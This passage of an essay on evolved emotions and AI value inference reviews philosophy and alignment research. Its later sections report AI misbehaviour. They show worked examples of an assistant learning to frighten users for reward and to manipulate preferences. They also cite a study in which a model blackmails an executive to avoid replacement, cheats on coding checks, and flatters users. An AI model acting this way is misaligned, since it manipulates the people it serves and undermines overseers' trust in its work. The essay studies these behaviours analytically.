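U₁ and U₂ both fit, although they rank saving the dog and helping the grandson differently. U₃ doesn't fit, because it ranks the outcome that is worse for both above outcomes that are better for one of them. Dearnaley thinks the intuitions clearly rank only a few outcomes, including human extinction, which ranks near the bottom.

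Dearnaley also wants to use evolution to explain how our preferences can be mistaken. We should expect preferences to serve us worse in conditions unlike those they evolved in, as our taste for sugar and fat does now. An AI could respect that taste, act on the preferences people would have if they had evolved in a modern city, or look for a better drug to control appetite.

Dearnaley acknowledges that evolutionary psychology doesn't determine which of these the AI should choose. Dearnaley would have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which brings back much of Yudkowsky's proposal. When a commenter pointed this out, Dearnaley agreed that calling the idea an alternative had been an oversimplification. Evolutionary psychology can help predict where people will make mistakes, but calling something a mistake still requires a judgement about what they would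 want.

Another commenter objected that human values conflict with one another and that many are dangerous, including the desire for dominance. The commenter argued that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development, so a definition based on evolved values will favour loyalty to one's tribe. Dearnaley replied that the definition covers only what the great majority share and leaves the rest open, and that it can also include conditional values. For example, if people who grow up in danger consistently care more about group cohesion, that pattern could itself be an adaptation. Dearnaley also thinks that intelligent people in a world of eight billion with nuclear weapons should treat the whole species, along with its pets, as one tribe. The commenter answered that technologically advanced tribes are killing each other now.

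Restricting the definition to shared values doesn't remove tribalism, because favouring one's own group is among the most widely shared tendencies. Dearnaley argues for a wider tribe because nuclear war is dangerous and extinction is final. These are good reasons, but they come from thinking about present conditions, and they override the evolved preference for one's own group.

The same difficulty arises over whether AI systems deserve moral concern. Dearnaley regards them as tools, like a beaver's dam, and argues that a properly designed AI would care about human well-being and not its own. In Dearnaley's view, treating it as a fellow creature would be a maladaptive error, and with a very capable AI the error could lead to human extinction. A third commenter replied that the suffering of any sentient being matters, whatever evolution favours. Dearnaley answered that the advice to avoid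 this error assumes only that readers don't want everyone to die. In that case, the reason to follow the advice is the risk of extinction, and calling the error maladaptive adds nothing to the argument.

### Judging an emotion by its object

When someone is afraid of a dog, we usually ask whether the dog is dangerous, not why humans evolved to feel fear. Several philosophers have built theories of emotion around the first kind of question.

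Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet hold that emotions are perceptions of value, or closely resemble them. Fear presents a dog as dangerous much as sight presents it as brown. This explains why an emotion can persist despite a contrary belief. A passenger can still be terrified after reading that flying is safe, just as two equal lines can still look unequal after we have measured them. On this view, an emotion gives a person some reason to believe that things are as it presents them, unless she has grounds to distrust it.

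The comparison with sight has limits, because we can ask someone to justify her anger, but it would be odd to ask her to justify seeing brown. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson therefore ask whether an emotion fits its object, meaning whether the object has the quality the emotion presents it as having. They distinguish this from whether the emotion is useful or morally right. Laughing at a joke about a colleague's stammer may be cruel, but the joke may still be funny. An emotion can also fit in kind but not in strength, like fury over a real but trivial insult.

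By this standard, neither the evolutionary origin of an emotion nor its usefulness is relevant. Fear of a venomous snake fits even if the capacity for fear evolved in response to something else. The fraud victim's love for a man she met online doesn't fit, because it presents him as loving her and he doesn't. Grief for the old dog fits if its death is a serious loss to the owner.

The owner's love plausibly presents the dog as a creature that needs her and that she would miss, and both are true. A critic could say that it presents the dog as her child, which would be false, but this is less plausible because she knows what a dog is and doesn't act as if she believed it was her child. To argue that her love doesn't fit, the critic has to say what it gets wrong about the dog, and naming the feeling's evolved function doesn't do that.

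Attachments pose another difficulty for this approach. If love fits a dog because of its qualities, a puppy with the same qualities should deserve as much love, and a better puppy should deserve more, which the owner would find absurd. The philosopher Niko Kolodny answers that love is justified by a relationship, which includes a shared past. On this view, the owner's years with her dog can justify a love that she doesn't feel for the puppy, while the history of her species can't.

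Street's argument creates a problem for anyone who says that we perceive values independent of us through our emotions. We can explain why fear often detects danger, since those who missed real dangers were more likely to die. But if a dog's life is worth a great deal regardless of what anyone feels, there is no similar explanation of how love could detect that worth. D'Arms and Jacobson avoid much of this problem because they think that what counts as shameful or funny depends partly on human sentiments. But they need to say whose sentiments set the standard when people differ.

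An emotion's evolutionary origin can still affect how much we should trust it as evidence. If selection made people take alarm at very weak signs of a predator, a sudden fright in the dark is poor evidence that one is there, though the fright is still appropriate if there is one.

### What the owner should do

Suppose the owner learns where her feelings probably come from, and this makes her wonder whether the dog's whimpering has influenced her. She goes home, thinks it over, and decides that 4,000 is a better figure than 5,000. The surgery now scores 0.8 × 4,000 − 3,000 = 200, so she should still pay for it. She should decline only if her figure falls below 3,750. On all of the views she may revise the figure, though they differ about why she might. The evolutionary story only prompted her to reconsider, and she lowered the figure on her own judgement.

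None of the views implies that she should give the money to her grandson because he carries her genes. Burnham and Phelan reject fitness as a measure of what is good, and Dearnaley counts pets, to some extent, as members of human society. On all the views, it would also be a mistake if fear led her to act as if the chance of success were 0.5 when the surgeon put it at 0.8.

The views differ if she has the facts right, has thought carefully and still values the dog's life at 5,000. For Street and Yudkowsky, she has no further standard to meet unless the figure conflicts with something else she cares about. Burnham and Phelan would say she might still be better off without the operation, though they offer no way to find out. Dearnaley's shared intuitions don't rank the dog against the grandson, so the choice is hers.

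D'Arms and Jacobson's standard could still count against her. If the surgery would give the dog only a few more months, most of them painful, the loss she is trying to prevent may be smaller than it feels. She could know this and still feel that losing the dog now would be unbearable, just as a passenger can know that the plane is safe and still be terrified.

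## Inferring human values from emotional choices

An AI assistant advising the dog's owner would need to know how much she values the dog, which it can't observe directly. It would have to infer this from what she does, what she says and perhaps her expression, often when she is frightened, angry or grieving.

A common approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the inverse method assumes people act optimally, and that even then many reward functions fit the same behaviour. An owner who pays 3,000 for a 0.8 chance of saving her dog might value its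 survival at 4,000 or at 40,000. Further observations can narrow the range. If she would pay 3,900 for the operation but not 4,100, she values the dog's survival at between 4,875 and 5,125.

### Random mistakes and emotional ones

People don't always choose what is best by their own standards, so researchers usually allow for mistakes. In the standard model, the probability that a person chooses an act a is

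P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common model of imperfect choice in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Developers also use it to train chatbots on people's comparisons between replies.

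When the owner must either pay for the surgery or decline it, the formula becomes

P(pay) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × advantage of paying))

If the dog's survival is worth 5,000 to her, paying has an advantage of 1,000. She pays with 73% probability if β is 0.001, and 95% if β is 0.003.

This model treats mistakes as random and expects costly ones to be rare. Fear produces mistakes that tend to go the same way. Suppose many owners value their dogs at 5,000 but, out of fear, act as if the 0.8 chance of success were 0.5. Paying then scores −500, and with β at 0.001 about 38% of them pay. A system that knows the true odds but makes no allowance for fear will look for a value V that explains this:

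0.8 × V − 3,000 = −500, so V = 3,125

Observing more owners who are frightened will only make the system more confident in the wrong figure. It would then advise them against paying 4,000 for a guaranteed cure that is worth 5,000 to them.

Anger causes a similar problem. Suppose the owner spends 300 pursuing a thief while furious. A system with one fixed reward function would conclude that hurting the thief is worth at least 300 to her, and might spend another 300 on revenge next month, when she no longer wants it. A system that lets the weights on her goals change with her mood can predict her behaviour better, but it still has to decide which mood's weights to act on.

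Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represent each value as a separate reward and infer how much weight each agent gives it. They tried their method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. They designed it for agents who act mainly on their values. If a driver avoided the motorway after a frightening accident, the method would presumably assign her a higher weight on safety, even if she thought her fear was silly.

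### Three explanations of one payment

Suppose the owner agrees to the surgery with the dog whimpering beside her. The dog's survival may really be worth 5,000 to her, or it may be worth 2,000 and the whimpering may be a cue that makes her act as if survival were worth 3,000 more. Paying has an advantage of 1,000 in her decision under both explanations, so they predict the same probability that she pays.

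If the dog is worth 5,000 to her, the assistant should help her book the operation. If it is worth 2,000, the surgery has a net value of 0.8 × 2,000 − 3,000 = −1,400 by her own values, and the assistant should suggest that she go home before deciding.

The obvious test is to ask her again at home, away from the dog. A lower answer there would also fit a third explanation, in which the dog is worth 5,000 and she underrates it by 3,000 when she can't see it.

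| Explanation | Value of the dog's survival | Choice beside the dog | Choice at home | Best choice by her own values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her love is steady | 5,000 | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| The whimper inflates her valuation | 2,000 | Pay | Decline | Decline |
| Absence deflates her valuation | 5,000 | Pay | Decline | Pay |

If she declines at home, her love isn't steady in the way the first row describes. The other two explanations both fit everything she has done, but they lead to opposite advice.

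### Why observation and simplicity are not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the difficulty is general. A person's policy is what she would do in every possible situation, and her planner is whatever turns her reward function into that behaviour, including all her biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy anyway.

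So even a system that knew everything the owner would ever do could not rule out any reward function. Whatever it then did on her behalf, its loss under at least one of these functions would be at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate an explanation. By that measure, some absurd explanations of a person do very well:

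- She wants nothing, and behaves as she does anyway.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always fails.

Any explanation that fits all her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. These three contain very little more than that, so no other explanation that fits can be much shorter.

Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite also adds only a few characters to a program. The opposite explanation for the surgery is that the dog's survival is worth −5,000 to the owner, that losing 3,000 in money is worth +3,000 to her, and that she always picks the option with the lowest score. Paying scores 0.8 × −5,000 + 3,000 = −1,000 and declining scores 0, so she pays. An assistant that believed this would try to help her by letting the dog die and getting rid of her savings.

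Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation of a real person is much longer than the absurd ones, because human biases are so detailed. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of every such effect. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to write the explanation. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character, but they would have to know the right explanation already.

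People judge what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that people seldom do the opposite of what they want. Another might be that people are less likely to be mistaken about a decision after sleeping on it, which would favour the owner's choice at home.

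Knowing how a person reached a decision can also help show what they value. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet by Bob at poker. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she called because her cards looked strong, she was after the money. If she ignored her cards and called because Bob seemed sure of winning, she was trying to lose. An observer might be able to tell which from her brain activity, but would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner.

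### Faces, biases and second thoughts

Suppose the clinic cancels the operation and the owner looks relieved. If the chance of relief is 0.6 when the dog is worth 2,000 to her and 0.2 when it is worth 5,000, an assistant that thought the two values equally likely should now consider the lower one three times as likely as the higher. But she may be relieved only because she no longer has to make a dreadful decision herself, and the assistant needs some basis for the 0.6 and 0.2.

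In 2018, Yang Wu and colleagues found that people could tell from someone's emotional reactions what she had wanted to happen. To work out what she had expected as well, they often needed to see her reactions to both the outcome she anticipated and the one she got.

Houlihan and colleagues (2023) modelled the reverse inference, from events to emotions, using a television game played for large sums. Two players each secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. The model infers from a player's choice what the player probably wanted and expected, including a wish to be fair or look good. It then compares these with the outcome to predict 20 emotions, such as guilt, envy and relief. Its predictions closely matched those of human observers, and a version in which players cared only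 about money did worse.

The model matched what observers thought the players would feel, which may differ from what the players felt. It describes a shared theory of emotion, which could supply some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people must have. That theory could also include shared errors, such as the subway passengers' belief that a narrow miss would cause more regret.

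The theorem also applies to facial expressions, because they are behaviour too. An assistant can learn from a smile only by assuming something about how expressions relate to feelings and wishes. Few studies have used expressions to teach machines. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, cited an experiment in which human emotional feedback helped an agent learn a simple grid task faster, but considered it an open question whether emotions were a practical way to give feedback.

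Another approach is to include particular biases in the model. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for people who overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred their biases and preferences together. In one example, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Another person takes a longer route to avoid the shop. If the model includes temptation, we can infer that both would rather eat at the café. Without it, we might infer that the first person prefers doughnuts and the second likes walking.

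By the same reasoning, if the owner leaves the dog with her sister before she talks to the surgeon, she may think its whimpering would mislead her. But she may instead find it painful to say no in front of the dog, like the dieter who avoids the steakhouse.

This approach works only if the list of biases is right, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system will misread people if researchers leave out an important one. Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed that systems learn the biases from data instead, but without some limit on what counts as a bias, the absurd explanations become possible again.

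Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a limit based on resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. A system built on this idea models people as taking sensible shortcuts rather than making arbitrary errors, and gives more weight to choices they have thought about for longer. This may be enough to rule out the absurd explanations, since someone who always chose the worst option would not be using their time and effort well. It also suits the case of an owner who panics and decides tonight, because her choice would get less weight. It helps less with the whimper, because responding to it could be a sensible shortcut, given that a dog's distress is usually a good sign that it needs help, but could also be part of what she cares about.

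Giving more weight to calm, considered judgements seems reasonable, and many people would ask for it. A calm owner can compare the surgery with her other plans and check the odds. But calm people often misjudge what they will feel or want later, as Ariely and Loewenstein's experiment suggested, and she may underestimate how much she will grieve. The assistant could ask her several times, in different moods, and then show her the answers. If she settles on one after seeing them all, the assistant has better evidence than any single answer would provide, though it still assumes that her final view is the one that counts.

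### Evolution as a source of prior odds

An assistant might use evolutionary theory to predict people's biases before observing anyone. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the possibility that behaviour that looks irrational now made good use of limited thinking in ancestral environments. If so, researchers could work out how people probably plan and rule out many models of human planning. But they consider this extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes human goals roughly match evolution's, which they do not.

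A modest version of the idea avoids that objection by using evolution only to predict which cues will affect people. Samuelson and Swinkels's models, for example, give a reason to expect that people will find it harder to refuse something they can see. But in those models the effect of the cue is part of the person's utility, not a distortion of it, so we could use them to predict that the owner would choose differently at home, but not to decide which choice is the mistake. Dearnaley's proposal to define human values as evolved preferences doesn't settle this either, because the owner's love and her response to whimpering both evolved.

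The assistant's advice can depend entirely on such prior assumptions. Suppose it has seen the owner only at the clinic and gives a probability q to the explanation that the whimper has inflated her valuation. Both of the original explanations predict that she will pay, so her payment leaves q unchanged. The expected value of the dog's survival to her is

(1 − q) × 5,000 + q × 2,000 = 5,000 − 3,000 × q

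The surgery is worthwhile if this exceeds 3,750, which requires q to be below about 0.42. An assistant that starts with q at 0.4 will recommend the surgery to her, and one that starts at 0.5 will advise her against it. Evolutionary psychology is nowhere near precise enough for us to choose between those figures.

### Preferences that the assistant can change

So far the assistant has only watched the owner, but in reality its advice can change how she feels and what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add this possibility to the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning. They give each person a cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what happens. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function.

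In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores 100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will therefore convert him if it expects at least three rounds. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple settings with two possible reward functions. A system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if she would score it clearly higher in the long run after the change.

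The same thing can happen with emotions alone. Suppose a pet-health assistant earns 1 point each time it reassures a calm owner and 5 each time it reassures an anxious one. It loses 3 points for alarming an owner, which leaves her anxious. Sending a calm owner three reassuring messages earns 3 points, but sending her an alarming message followed by two reassuring ones earns −3 + 5 + 5 = 7. The assistant learns to frighten her, and she is truly grateful each time it reassures her.

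Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose evaluation should count, and found problems with all of them:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The person's at each moment | The system changes her into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier wishes count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The system holds her to wishes she has outgrown |
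| Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| The person's at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, with no thought for the future | The system may still use quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Those of one version of her that the designers think is right | The designers have to choose the version |
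| Those of every version she could become, none of whom may lose by the system's existence | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

Serving a person's original wishes can go badly, even though it sounds safest, as in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant encourages him until he succeeds, but he then hates being a poet. If the assistant still serves his original wish, it will keep encouraging him.

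Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule in the table themselves. It would let an assistant tell the dog's owner the surgeon's true figure, provided that she would be glad of it whether calm or afraid. It would forbid the assistant to push her either way if her calm self and her frightened self disagreed about the surgery. But staying silent isn't neutral for her, because the dog may die in the meantime.

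Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that a system may have a reason to manipulate someone even when it is nearly sure what she wants. Suppose an assistant assigns a 95% probability to its owner's real wishes being those she has when left alone, and 5% to her really wanting whatever it persuades her to want. Leaving her alone is worth 10. Persuading her to want something very easy to supply is worth 300 if the second possibility is true and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 0.05 × 300 = 15. The assistant will therefore manipulate her, even though it assigns a 95% probability to this doing her no good.

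Carroll and colleagues use very small examples and assume that the system is given every reward function and the way each one changes. They note that this makes the result more troubling, because even perfect knowledge of someone's possible preferences would not determine which of them a system should serve. They take some comfort from the fact that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

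### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think alignment researchers are wrong to aim at preferences. In their view, a person constructs her preferences from her reasons and values when she has to choose, so a system that knows only her preferences will often guess wrongly about new cases. The owner might want the surgery because she loves the dog, or because she promised her late husband that she would look after it. Either reason could make the dog's survival worth 5,000 to her. But if she got another dog, the promise would give her no reason to pay for the new dog's surgery.

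They also object that a utility function ranks every pair of options, while people sometimes have no ranking. If the owner were exactly indifferent between her dog and her savings, a discount of 50 on the surgery would lead her to choose it. If she can't compare the two, the discount will make no difference, and she may find the offer insulting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, combines the evaluations as far as she can, and then decides. The second step may leave some options unranked, so the model can represent an owner who refuses to put a price on her dog.

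They argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than satisfy preferences, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. They accept that rewards work well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. A good assistant might have to give the dog's owner accurate odds, avoid using the whimpering to sway her, consider how much the dog will suffer and leave the decision to her. It could do this without knowing whether the dog is worth 5,000 or 2,000 to her.

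That is an advantage, but the assistant must still infer what people want. If the owner is unconscious in hospital and the clinic needs an answer tonight, a good assistant has to estimate what she would have chosen. A rule against manipulation also requires some view of which influences are legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues found no formula for deciding that. People will disagree about the standards too. Some would want the assistant to mention that 3,000 could help a grandson, and others would call that pressure.

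*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the criticism further. It describes preferences as layered, from passing wants to long-term commitments, and argues that people partly form them while interacting with an AI system. A developer who checks only whether users get what they ask for can't tell whether the system respects users or has shaped their requests. Companion apps raise the same worry. The owner's second thoughts are also harder to interpret if she has spent the week discussing them with the assistant.

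### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Large language models learn from human writing, much of it about what people feel and why, so they might pick up the assumptions people use to interpret one another. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time of the study, has internal representations of emotions and that these affect its behaviour.

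The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a pattern of activity, or vector, for each emotion. The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling great, the "terrified" vector was much more active for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000.

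To find out whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity a score like a chess player's rating. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher it tended to score, with a correlation of 0.71. The researchers then steered the model by adding vectors to its internal activations. Adding "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

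Steering also changed how the model behaved under pressure. In one test, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that learned a company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair.

| Steering | Trials in which the model blackmailed the executive |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
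| Less "calm" | 66% |

Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so bad feelings do not simply cause bad behaviour. A little added anger made blackmail more common, but a lot led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. Elster's point that rage can spoil revenge seems to apply here.

In another test, the model was given programming tasks with checks it could not pass without cheating. The share of attempts in which it cheated rose from about 5% when the researchers suppressed the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they added it. Even when the added vector had led the model to cheat, its written reasoning sometimes showed no sign of desperation. In those cases, anyone inferring its motives from what it wrote would have missed the cause, much as an observer at the clinic can't see whether fear or thrift made an owner decline.

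Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and stress that such patterns don't show that the model feels anything. The patterns mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting internal mood. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the patterns also don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as human emotions do. They would hardly count as emotions by Tooby and Cosmides' definition, which requires a program that coordinates many others.

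The study gives little evidence about whether the model understands what its users value, because the choices it measured were the model's own. The model does represent the current speaker's emotions separately from the other person's, and it uses the same patterns for users, fictional characters and itself. When a user wrote that a dog had died after fourteen years, the "sad" vector activated. But an owner would grieve whether the dog had been worth 5,000 to her or 2,000, so the model can't infer from her grief which surgery she would have been right to buy.

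Representing a kindly emotion can even make the model less helpful. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was afraid to paint. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the belief. With the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the belief. That was less helpful because the user presumably wanted to stop being afraid, and needed the truth for that. Across many tests, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more inclined to flatter, and suppressing them made it harsher.

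Human writing may still contain much of what a system needs to interpret emotional choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models may have learned roughly what people mean by words such as "helpful" and "honest", and the same texts show how people judge one another's mistakes. Researchers could test this by having a model read what pet owners said before deciding whether to pay for a costly operation, then predict which owners would stand by their decision a year later. They would need to include owners who declined the operation and keep the model from advising any owners before the follow-up.
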